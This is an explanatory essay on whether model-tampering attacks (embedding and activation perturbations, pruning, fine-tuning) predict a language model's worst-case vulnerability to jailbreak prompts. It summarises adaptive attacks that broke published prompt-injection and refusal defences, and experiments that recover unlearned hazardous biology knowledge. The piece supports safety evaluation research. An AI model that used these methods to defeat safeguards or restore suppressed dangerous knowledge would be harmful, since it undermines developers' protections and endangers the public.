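# Model tampering attacks as predictors of worst-case vulnerability to prompts

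## What prompt tests miss and what tampering attacks change

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, tries to make a language model produce harmful output by changing only its input text. A tampering attack has the same goal but changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model, the intermediate results of its calculations, or the parameters it learned in training. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can run only prompt attacks, while its developer and outside testers with enough access can run both kinds. Some researchers argue that these testers should use tampering to learn how vulnerable a model is to prompts, because if its safeguards fail after slight internal changes, some prompt can probably get past them too, even if nobody has found it yet.

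### One pass through a model

The main experiments on this question use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list of about 128,000. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a table. These vectors pass through 32 layers in turn. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and transforms the vector at every position. The vectors a layer outputs are called its activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

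The weights are the roughly eight billion numbers that govern all these steps, including the table of embeddings. Training sets them, and they stay the same across prompts, whereas the activations depend on the prompt. Someone typing a prompt can therefore influence the calculation only by choosing tokens. At each position, the possible vectors form a continuous space with 4,096 dimensions, but typed text can reach only about 128,000 points in it.

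### Refusal training and unlearning

After pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model will continue almost any text plausibly, including dangerous text. Developers have two main ways to suppress its harmful capabilities.

Refusal training makes the model decline requests that it could answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of data for it. The first pairs harmful requests with refusals that the model learns to imitate. The second pairs each request with a harmless and a harmful response, and training shifts the model towards the harmless one, which is labelled as better. Neither procedure removes knowledge from the model. The survey also cites evidence that the change is shallow, from Qi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to the first few tokens of the response.

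Unlearning tries to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that this gives deeper safety, since a jailbroken model cannot pass on what it no longer contains. Their method pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction when it processes hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text. The DeepMind survey sets a stringent standard for unlearning: restoring the capability should be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Researchers dispute whether any existing method meets this standard, and the survey's heading is the more modest "capability suppression".

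An attack on refusal training has to elicit an answer that the model can already give, while an attack on unlearning has to recover an answer that seems to be gone. If the knowledge really is gone, no prompt will retrieve it.

### The worst case, and why testers cannot reach it

How bad can a model's output get when someone chooses the prompt with care? The question has an exact form once one fixes a set S of permitted prompts and a function h that scores the harmfulness of what model M produces in response to a prompt p. Worst-case prompt vulnerability is the highest score in the set:

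$$V(M,S)=\max_{p\in S} h(M,p)$$

*JailBound* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreak evaluation, uses much the same construction, with a set of candidate attacks for each harmful request and an idealised rule that selects the most effective one.

No tester can score every prompt in S, so she tries a smaller set T and reports the highest score she saw. Because T is a subset of S, that score is a lower bound on the true maximum. The model can behave at least that badly, but the test doesn't show how much worse, if at all, it can get.

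Prompt tests leave almost all possible prompts untried. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10^102 strings of that length, which is only a sentence or so, while the usual estimate for particles is around 10^80.

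Inputs that fool a model are harder to search for in text than in images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by any small amount, so gradient descent, which computes the direction to adjust each number, easily finds images that fool classifiers. Text is made of discrete tokens, with no values in between. The DeepMind survey cites security researcher Nicholas Carlini's remark that it is unclear how anyone would check whether a model had become robust to text jailbreaks, because finding them means solving a hard discrete search problem.

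The definition also gives no number until S and h are specified. Prompt length is the most obvious thing to specify, since the maximum over 20-token suffixes may be far below the maximum over whole documents. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) say that any evaluation must state its token budget, its system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the user's text) and the kind of response the attacker wants. They warn that small differences in such settings can make results differ considerably between studies.

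Tests that use only single messages also leave multi-round attacks out of S. In these attacks, the attacker builds up context over several messages and gradually steers the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks, treats them as a separate class.

Unlike prompt length and number of turns, the attacker's budget doesn't affect which harmful prompts exist, only which ones someone could find. A prompt that would take longer than the age of the universe to find raises the mathematical maximum but endangers no one. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether S contains every prompt of a given form or only those that an attacker with stated means could find, and the maximum could differ greatly between the two.

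That leaves the harm measure, h. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking changed with how success was measured. Xu and colleagues add that an attack can look highly effective but fail to reproduce consistently, so the definition of h should state whether one bad response is enough or whether the score averages over several attempts.

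### Twelve defences under stronger attack

The best attack a tester finds can fall far short of the best one possible. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computation. Their methods included gradient-based search over tokens, reinforcement learning (in which one language model learns by trial and error to write attacks on another), an evolutionary search that rewrites promising attempts, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

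Only two of the 12 mainly concern harmful requests from the user. One, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its designers optimised against known attacks; it gave way in 98% of cases. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model so that its activations go off course on harmful topics, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The other ten defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email. That is a different danger, but the logic of lower bounds applies to it unchanged, and the injection tests allow a clean comparison. On a benchmark of simulated office tasks, Nasr and colleagues recorded the success of one fixed attack template and then of their evolutionary search:

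| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

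On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked, with or without a defence. A tester who tried only that template would have reported zero vulnerability for every row.

The search did not reach the worst-case success rate either. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search had a single run. Still, the human results showed that 69% was only a lower bound. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Adaptive testing has since become a condition of credible safety claims, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper on defences that monitor activations. Such testing raises the lower bound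 but does not establish an upper bound.

### The tampering attacks

Tampering attacks avoid the discrete search over text by changing embeddings, activations or weights instead. These are continuous, so gradient descent works on them directly. Che and colleagues compared the following attacks with prompt attacks, and the attack settings show how small the changes can be.

An embedding attack optimises the vectors that represent the input tokens. Schwinn and colleagues described a simple version in 2023. The attacker picks a target reply that begins by agreeing to the request, runs the model, measures how far its output is from the target, and changes every number in the prompt's embeddings by a small step that brings the output closer to the target. After a few rounds, the vectors no longer correspond to any words. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, an earlier Meta model, the attack took 8.8 rounds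 on average and always produced the agreeing opening, though this is a weaker result than a full harmful answer. Che and colleagues use a version that caps the total size of the change.

A latent attack applies the same optimisation at an intermediate layer, in this case the fifth. The prompt enters as ordinary text, and the attacker adds an optimised vector to that layer's activations. The later layers then process activations that the text alone did not produce.

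Pruning deletes weights. Che and colleagues used Wanda, a pruning method developed to make models smaller. It scores each weight by its size and the size of the inputs it multiplies, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Che and colleagues removed 15% of the weights this way. The method isn't designed to produce harmful output, so any that returns is a side effect.

Benign fine-tuning briefly continues the model's training on harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles. Che and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This training doesn't target the safeguards either, but it may weaken them.

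Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on a few examples chosen to bring back the suppressed behaviour. The attacks on refusal-trained models used 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The attacks on models that had undergone unlearning used 64 or 400 extracts from biology papers, on hazardous topics in some runs and harmless ones in others. Each attack trained either all the weights or a LoRA adapter for one to 50 steps.

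Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal, meaning that a single modification has to work on many requests, including ones not used in the optimisation. Otherwise, an attacker could optimise a vector to force the letter of the right answer to one multiple-choice question, and the correct reply would not be evidence of what the model had retained. Forcing that letter would not improve the answers to unseen questions.

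Tampering attacks also take little compute. GCG, the best-known gradient-guided search for harmful token strings, needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model in these experiments. The embedding and latent attacks each needed 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes, which compute the gradients, and fine-tuning needed a few dozen at most. The counts are only roughly comparable because text length differed between attacks.

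### Two measures of harm

WMDP-Bio, the measure for unlearned models, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues assembled with subject experts. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the experts wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. Guessing gives 25%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70% before any unlearning. Attack success here means the rise in accuracy after an attack, in percentage points. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. An unlearned model could also score low because the knowledge is present but suppressed, and attacks are a way to check for this.

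StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024), tests refusal with a set of forbidden requests and an automated grader. The grader scores how much useful information a response gives, so a response that agrees to help but offers nothing useful scores low. Souly and colleagues found that earlier methods significantly overstated the success of jailbreaks. Their explanation is that prompts that get past refusal training also tend to make the model less capable. Tampering can cause the same problem by damaging a model until it accepts every request but answers none of them sensibly.

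### The proposal

Che and colleagues propose tampering as a complement to prompt testing, drawing on safety engineering. Engineers test critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect in use, and design buildings to withstand several times the intended load. By the same reasoning, evaluators should test a language model with attacks that go beyond anything a user could type. Che and colleagues address the danger that someone tampers with a model whose weights are public. They also ask whether evaluators can use tampering to learn about prompt attacks that do not yet exist, against any model, including those that users reach only through a chat window.

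Evaluators cannot test against attacks that do not exist yet, so the experiments use held-out prompt attacks as substitutes. The evaluator sets these attacks aside while estimating a model's worst-case vulnerability, then uses them to check the estimate. The authors claim that the success of tampering attacks "can empirically predict and offer conservative estimates" for the success of held-out attacks, based mainly on tests of 65 models with suppressed biology knowledge. If the claim holds more widely, a developer could base a release decision on the tampered model's behaviour instead of on the best prompt that its testers found.

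The building analogy only partly supports this. An engineer who doubles the load on a floor applies more of the same force that people and furniture exert, so a floor that survives the test will survive ordinary use. A few steps of fine-tuning stress a model differently than a prompt does, so a model could withstand one and fail under the other. Predicting vulnerability to prompts from tampering results therefore requires either proof that resisting tampering implies resisting prompts or measurements across many models, which Che and colleagues supply.

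## What it takes for one attack to bound or predict another

Che and colleagues claim that tampering results both predict the success of prompt attacks and estimate it conservatively. An attack's results can do either one without the other. Two other claims are easy to confuse with these, and each of the four needs different evidence.

Tampering gives a *guaranteed bound* if it logically must elicit at least as much harm as any prompt in a stated set. Only a proof can establish this, and the claim is false if any prompt in the set elicits more harm than tampering does on even one model.

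An *observed bound* means that, on all or nearly all the models tested so far, the tampering attack elicited at least as much harm as the prompt attacks the testers ran. It may not hold for the next model.

*Correlation* is measured across a group of models. Tampering correlates with prompt attacks if the models most vulnerable to one also tend to be the most vulnerable to the other, regardless of which attack scores higher.

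A tester who has already run some prompt attacks has an estimate of the model's vulnerability. Tampering provides *added information* if its result makes that estimate more accurate.

### Five invented models

Suppose we know the worst-case success of prompt attacks on five models, and a tester tries two tampering attacks on each model.

| Model | Prompt attacks | Tampering attack A | Tampering attack B |
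|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 90% | 15% |
| 4 | 40% | 95% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 25% |

Attack A's success rate is at least 40 percentage points above that of the prompts on every model, so it is an observed upper bound in every case. Its correlation with prompt success is still zero. To compute a correlation, one multiplies each model's difference from the average on one measure by its difference from the average on the other, adds the products, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. The averages are 30% for the prompts and 92% for attack A, and the products are 40, −30, 0, 30 and −40, which add up to zero.

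Attack B always scores exactly half of what the prompts score, so its correlation with them is 1, but it understates every model's vulnerability to prompts.

The difference matters when a developer uses the scores to decide which models to release. It might release only models on which prompt attacks succeed less than 30% of the time, which would admit models 1 and 2. Applying the same threshold to attack A's scores would admit no models, and applying it to attack B's would admit all five, including three that fail the original rule.

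Doubling attack B's score gives the right answer, but to learn that factor, a tester needs models whose worst-case prompt vulnerability she already knows. Prompt tests give only lower bounds on that vulnerability, so in practice she would calibrate against the best prompts found so far. She would also have to assume that the same factor holds for the next model, which its developer may have trained in a new way. Calibration can't help with attack A, which shows only that prompt success is below about 90% and gives no reason to prefer model 1 to model 5.

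A clean record of exceeding prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that beats the prompts on only 86% of models has about a one-in-twenty chance of beating them on 20 models in a row, even if the models are independent. The record also covers only the prompts that testers found. If the 50% for model 5 came from a mediocre search and a better one reached 97%, attack A would no longer bound that model. Jumps of this size do happen, as when the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero.

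An attack can improve a prediction even if its own scores are uncorrelated with the worst case, as attack A's are. Suppose the tester can run only one weak prompt attack, which scores 5, 20, 25, 40 and 45% on the five models. It finds the true worst case for models 2 and 4 and falls five points short on the other three, which are the only models on which attack A scored 90%. If she adds five points whenever attack A scores 90%, she recovers all five worst cases.

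A perfectly correlated attack can also add nothing. If she already had a prompt attack that scored 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, attack B would give her the same numbers again. With only five models, a helpful pattern can turn up by chance, so a real test has to fit the rule on some models and check it on others, as Che and colleagues do with regression.

### The containment argument

There is a good argument that embedding attacks give a guaranteed bound. Let E(t) be the embedding of token t. The model converts a prompt of n tokens into the sequence E(t₁), …, E(tₙ), and everything it computes afterwards depends on the text only through these vectors.

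An attacker who can feed vectors to the model directly can therefore feed it exactly these, and the model will respond as if someone had typed the prompt. She can also feed it sequences that no text would produce. The prompts of length n thus form a subset of all the sequences of n vectors, and the maximum over a set is never lower than the maximum over a subset:

$$\max_{e\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times d}} h(M,e)\;\ge\;\max_{p\in S_n} h(M,p)$$

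Here d is the number of entries in each vector, Sₙ is the set of all prompts of n tokens, and h is the harm score for model M. A tester's best prompt gives a lower bound because the prompts she tries are a subset of all prompts. By the same reasoning, the worst prompt can do no more harm than the worst vector input, because prompts are a subset of vector inputs. This helps the tester because she can search the vector inputs. The inequality still holds with a text filter in front of the model, since the filter can only reduce the harm that typed prompts achieve.

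Researchers who tune prompts for ordinary tasks also reached this conclusion. Li and Liang observed in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) that tuning the embeddings alone puts an upper bound on what a search over discrete prompts can achieve, because a discrete prompt has to match the embeddings of real words. Petrov, Torr and Bibi's theoretical study *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024) notes that every token prompt has a corresponding soft prompt (a sequence of optimised vectors), but the reverse does not hold.

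Petrov and his co-authors also compared what a freely chosen vector and a single token can make a model say. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a one-token prompt can lead to at most as many different replies as there are tokens in the vocabulary. They constructed a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in which one freely chosen vector can produce any reply of a given length. Because that network is artificial and amounts to a lookup table, they also tested LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. It gave 24,426 distinct completions when they prompted it with each of its 32,000 tokens. By varying a single vector, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences, and they did not claim to have found them all. The worst behavior an embedding attack can produce may therefore be much worse than any prompt can produce, which would make the bound valid but loose.

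### Conditions for the guarantee

The inequality compares two maxima, but an actual attack is a procedure with particular settings, so the guarantee applies to it only if it meets several conditions.

The attack has to control the same positions as the prompts it is supposed to cover. Optimising ten vectors after a request covers ten-token suffixes. It guarantees nothing about longer suffixes, text placed before the request, or prompts that rephrase the request itself. Strictly, it doesn't cover shorter suffixes either, because they occupy fewer positions, so the attacker has to repeat the search for every length up to her limit. A conversation of several messages is one long token sequence, and the argument covers it only if the attacker's vectors can occupy every position in it. Schwinn and colleagues warn that the narrower the conditions under which a defence was tested, the more likely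 it is to break when someone loosens them.

The attacker also has to fit the vectors to requests in the same way a prompt attacker would. A universal attack uses a single set of vectors for all requests, so its maximum bounds only universal prompts, not prompts that a user tailors to one request.

A second condition is that any cap on the size of an embedding change must be large enough to allow the embeddings of all real tokens. Caps come from research on images, where an attacker wants people not to notice the change. That reason doesn't apply to embeddings, which people don't see. Schwinn and colleagues set no cap, but Che and colleagues did.

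A toy model shows the effect of a cap. Suppose every prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of four, and each embedding is one number instead of several thousand. The tokens have embeddings −2, 0, 1 and 3, and elicit harm of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Harm peaks at 0.9 at the point 2, where there is no token, and is linear between these five points. The worst-case prompt vulnerability is 0.4, from the token at 3.

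A tester starts at the token at 0 and allows the vector to move by at most 1. The highest harm between −1 and 1 is 0.3, so she reports less than the 0.4 a user could elicit by typing the token at 3. Without the cap, she climbs past 1 to the peak at 2 and reports 0.9, more than twice what any user could elicit. Converting the vector back into text doesn't preserve the result, since the nearest tokens, at 1 and 3, elicit only 0.3 and 0.4. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, encountered this problem in real models and added a penalty that keeps the vectors close to real tokens during the search.

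Caps between these extremes are no easier to interpret. With a cap of 2, the tester can reach every point from −2 to 2 and reports 0.9. Her estimate is conservative even though the most harmful token is still out of reach, so containment can't be the reason. Harm first rises above 0.4 at a distance of about 1.17 from her starting point. Any smaller cap gives an underestimate and any larger one an overestimate, and she can't find this distance without knowing the worst prompt. A capped attack can therefore exceed every prompt on many models without any guarantee that it will do so on others.

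The search also has to find the maximum. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt of bounded length for a given transformer and task is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is just as hard, even when the task is a single question and answer. The proof constructs a transformer for which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logical puzzle, so it covers the hardest cases and doesn't show how hard the search is for any particular model.

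Gradient descent on embeddings isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful input either, because it moves step by step towards higher harm and may stop at a lower peak. Suppose that the token at 1 elicits 0.15 instead of 0.3. Harm then decreases on both sides of the token at 0, so a tester who starts there gets stuck and reports 0.2, even with no cap. If she had started from the token at 3, she would have reached 0.9. Restarting the search from many points makes such failures less common but doesn't rule them out.

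The result of an embedding attack is therefore also a lower bound, but on the maximum harm over embeddings rather than over prompts. Neither this result nor the harm from the worst prompt can exceed that maximum, but either could be the higher of the two.

The last condition is that the attack should maximise harm itself, not a stand-in for it. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the input, so attackers usually maximise the probability of a chosen reply. In the toy model, that probability might peak at −1, and the search would then end where harm is 0.15, lower than at three of the four real tokens. Schwinn and colleagues saw something similar with Llama-2, which sometimes began the intended reply and then repeated the same phrase over and over.

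### Latent attacks

After a latent attack on the fifth layer, the later layers work only from the altered activations. Let a(p) stand for the activations at that layer, at every position, when the prompt is p. An attacker who starts from p and wants the effect of another prompt q of the same length can add the difference:

$$\delta = a(q)-a(p)$$

From there on, the calculation is the same as it would have been for q. Prompts are therefore a special case of latent attacks too, provided that the attacker can add any vector at every position. She also has to correct the activations for each new token as the model writes its reply, because in the first five layers that token draws on activations that still come from p.

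Adding vectors at only some positions isn't enough to bound prompt attacks. Suppose an attacker changes the fifth-layer activations of an opening instruction but not those of the question after it. The question's positions have already absorbed information from the original instruction in earlier layers, and the change doesn't remove it. The latent attack that Che and colleagues ran changes only some positions and also limits the size of the change, so it isn't guaranteed to bound prompt attacks.

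The difficulty disappears if the attacker controls the opening positions at every layer, as in prefix-tuning, which replaces the activations there with optimised vectors. Petrov and colleagues explain that any soft prompt is a special case, because the attacker can set the vectors at the deeper layers to whatever the model would have computed there from the soft prompt. This works for any request that follows, since each position in these models depends only on itself and earlier positions, so later text can't alter the opening activations. They conclude that prefix-tuning can do everything soft prompts can, and that soft prompts can do everything ordinary prompts can.

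Suffixes don't fit into this scheme because a suffix's activations depend on the request before it, so no fixed set of vectors can match them for every request. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether suffixes are more expressive than prefixes. The question matters here because GCG optimises a suffix.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could reproduce a model's activations after someone has changed them directly. Under what they describe as practical assumptions, they proved that almost surely none could, and they illustrated the result on three widely used models. They caution against treating the success of activation steering, which includes latent attacks, as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

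Their theorem is compatible with containment, which runs in the other direction. It is also less surprising than it may sound, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while activations vary continuously. A change to the activations chosen without regard to prompts will therefore almost never match the activations that any prompt produces. The theorem does not show that the model is safe, since a prompt could produce an equally harmful reply through quite different activations. It does show that a successful latent attack does not by itself imply that some prompt works in the same way.

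### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that the model uses for every input, while a prompt attacker can choose a different prompt for each request. Fine-tuning can reproduce the effect of every prompt only if, for each one, it can reach weights that make the model answer requests as the original model would with that prompt in front. Nothing about how models work guarantees this.

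In a precise sense, a prompt acts like a change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that when a simplified transformer block, the unit that makes up each layer, processes a token after some preceding text, the effect is the same as if the block had altered weights and no preceding text. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this result to any token and any block, in an architecture closer to those in use. But the required change in weights depends on the token as well as the preceding text, so a single prompt corresponds to different weights at different points in the text, whereas a fine-tuned model has the same weights throughout.

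One might reply that changing weights is simply more powerful than writing prompts, so fine-tuning ought to be the stronger attack anyway. Petrov and colleagues do hold that prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. Their reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which each position takes in information from others. Each position divides its attention among the available positions in shares that add up to 1. Suppose that a prefix of one vector s takes a share α of the attention of position i. The share $A_{ij}$ that this position used to give to any other position j becomes

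$$A'_{ij}=(1-\alpha)\,A_{ij}$$

and the output of the attention layer at position i changes from t to

$$t'=\alpha\,W s+(1-\alpha)\,t$$

where W is a matrix of fixed weights. The prefix shrinks all the other shares by the same factor and pushes the output in one fixed direction, Ws. In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some sentence, no prefix can change that in the same layer. A prefix can affect attention in the layers above, though in more limited ways than new weights can.

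Experiments on very small transformers tested the consequences. One model that had learned to sort digits in ascending order got 91% of sequences right. After full fine-tuning on descending order, it sorted 85% of sequences correctly in that order, but with a tuned prefix it sorted none correctly. Another model had learned four tasks in equal proportion: ascending order, descending order, adding one and adding two. A prefix could make it perform any one of them with 90 to 98% accuracy. In a larger model with the same training, a prefix produced a new combination, sorting and then adding one, 93% of the time, but it reached only 1% on a counting task that needed a skill the model had never learned. On the counting task in a smaller model, a prefix reached zero while a LoRA adapter with exactly as many parameters reached 92%, so the number of adjustable parameters wasn't the obstacle.

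Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has but are unlikely to teach it entirely new ones. They infer that when jailbreaks succeed, safety training has only masked the harmful skill. Other theoretical work finds similar limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes data that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise through prompt tuning, because two of the examples share a token that ties their outputs together. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor that updates on the prompt as evidence. On this view, some tasks require changing the weights because no prompt is good enough.

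These results show that weight changes can achieve some things that prompts cannot. But a guaranteed bound requires that a fine-tuning attack elicits whatever harm a prompt can. The results also compare everything that weights could express with everything that prompts could, whereas an attack of one to 50 training steps reaches only weights close to the original ones, in a direction set by its few examples. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request except those containing one odd string of characters. A short fine-tuning run could easily fail to undo the refusals, while the string would work every time. Petrov and colleagues also caution that they mostly studied toy problems, so it is unclear how far these limits on prompts apply to large models.

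An attacker with unlimited fine-tuning could overwrite any model with one that complies with every request. Fine-tuning would then be guaranteed to succeed at least as well as any prompt, but every model would get the same top score, which would reflect the attacker's training data instead of the developer's safeguards. A short fine-tuning attack is informative because some models withstand it, but those models may still be vulnerable to a prompt. The case for treating fine-tuning results as conservative therefore has to rest on experiments in which fine-tuning succeeded at least as well as prompts.

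## The test on 65 models with suppressed biology knowledge

No proof shows that a few steps of fine-tuning, or a capped change to the activations, will elicit as much harm as the worst prompt. The case for using tampering attacks as predictors therefore depends on measurements across many models that differ in how well they resist attack. Che and colleagues made such models by suppressing one model's biology knowledge in different ways and to different degrees, then ran the same eleven attacks on every version.

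### Eight unlearning methods

Every version started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training used 1,600 extracts from biology papers on hazardous topics (the forget set) and up to 1,600 extracts from Wikipedia (the retain set). The retain set helps preserve the model's other abilities.

Two of the eight methods train the model's outputs. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, while ELM trains it to respond to hazardous biology as a model without the knowledge would. Five methods work on the activations. RMU is the activation-pushing method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. RMU+LAT adds adversarial changes to the activations during training, to make the suppression hold under attack. RepNoise makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Representation rerouting (RR), the technique behind Circuit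 Breakers, turns them at right angles to the original ones. Circuit Breakers is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. PB&J looks for projections of the activations that do the most damage on the forget set and the least elsewhere.

The eighth method, TAR, trains the model directly against tampering. At each training step, a simulated attacker briefly fine-tunes the model, and the training then adjusts the weights to make that attack fail.

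Che and colleagues chose settings that made the unlearning progress gradually, then saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) from each training run. This gave 64 models, some close to the original and others that showed little biology knowledge. The 65th is a TAR model that the method's developers had already released. Che and colleagues have published the 64 checkpoints and the full results, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

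### Five prompt attacks

The tampering attacks were embedding and latent attacks, pruning, benign fine-tuning, and adversarial fine-tuning of either a LoRA adapter or all the weights. There were five prompt attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt swap tokens in a starting text, using gradients to choose the swaps. BEAST extends a text token by token, guided by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. In PAIR, a second language model writes a suffix and revises it based on how accurately the target model answered with it. The last is a prefix that Che and colleagues wrote by hand, which presents the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key.

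Each attack had to work on all questions with the same added text, so Che and colleagues changed two of the published methods. PAIR normally writes a new prompt for each request. BEAST normally puts its tokens at the end, where the search could have picked up the answer choices, so they put the tokens between the question and the choices. They also tried translations into other languages and prompts packed with many example answers, but dropped both because neither ever worked in their setting.

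### Scoring the unlearning

Training that wrecks a model also lowers its score on WMDP-Bio, the benchmark of hazardous biology questions. To tell this apart from successful unlearning, Che and colleagues gave each unlearned model M′ a score that compares it with the original model M:

$$S(M')=\frac{[a(M)-a(M')]-[u(M)-u(M')]}{a(M)-0.25}$$

Here a is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing, and u is general ability. Half of u comes from MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and can therefore detect loss of fluency. MMLU and AGIEval, two multiple-choice tests, contribute a quarter each. A model that drops to guessing on hazardous biology and loses no general ability scores 1, and the original model scores 0.

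For example, the best RR checkpoint's WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26, a loss of 0.44, while its general ability fell from about 0.65 to 0.64, a loss of 0.01. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the highest of any method.

The correlations weight each model by this score, so early checkpoints that have lost little and broken models that have lost too much hardly affect them. This is appropriate because developers want to know about models they might release. However, the count of models on which tampering beats prompts is unweighted, and 17 of the 65 models come from GradDiff and TAR, whose best checkpoints could barely write fluent text.

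### What the attacks recovered

The table gives the WMDP-Bio accuracy of each method's best-scoring checkpoint before any attack, after the most successful prompt attack, and after the most successful tampering attack.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
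| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Unlearning with RR lowered accuracy by 44 points. The best of five prompt attacks recovered two of them, leaving the model three points above guessing. The best tampering attack recovered 40. A tester with only the prompt results could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The tampering result makes that very hard to believe, but it doesn't establish that some prompt could bring the model to 66%. The worst case for prompts is at least 28%, and this row doesn't narrow it further. Some evidence suggests it may be well above 28%. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a model protected by the same technique, their reinforcement-learning search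 got past the protection on every request. However, that model had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt that overcomes a refusal may not recover suppressed knowledge.

On the original model, however, prompts raised accuracy by five points and tampering by only one. Its knowledge had not been suppressed, so fine-tuning had nothing to restore, but a good prompt could still help it use that knowledge better. Tampering was therefore the stronger attack on models with suppressed knowledge to recover, but not in general. It is most likely to be weaker than prompts on the earliest checkpoints, which resemble the original model.

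### How much fine-tuning it took

In one version of full fine-tuning, Che and colleagues trained the models for a single step on 64 extracts from biology papers without hazardous content. This raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight suppression methods. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught the models dangerous biology, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

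The paper is inconsistent about how long the other runs were. Che and colleagues write in the text that all the fine-tuning experiments used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine settings in their appendix use 400 examples, three of them with 50 steps and the fourth with 25. The 25 also looks doubtful, since two passes through 400 examples in batches of 16 take 50 steps. An earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, gave the limit as 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Whichever limit is right, the single-step result supports the claim that unlearning is easy to undo. The comparison with prompts depends more on the length of the runs, because longer runs make a stronger attack. A tester who stopped at 16 steps might find that fine-tuning beats the prompts on fewer models.

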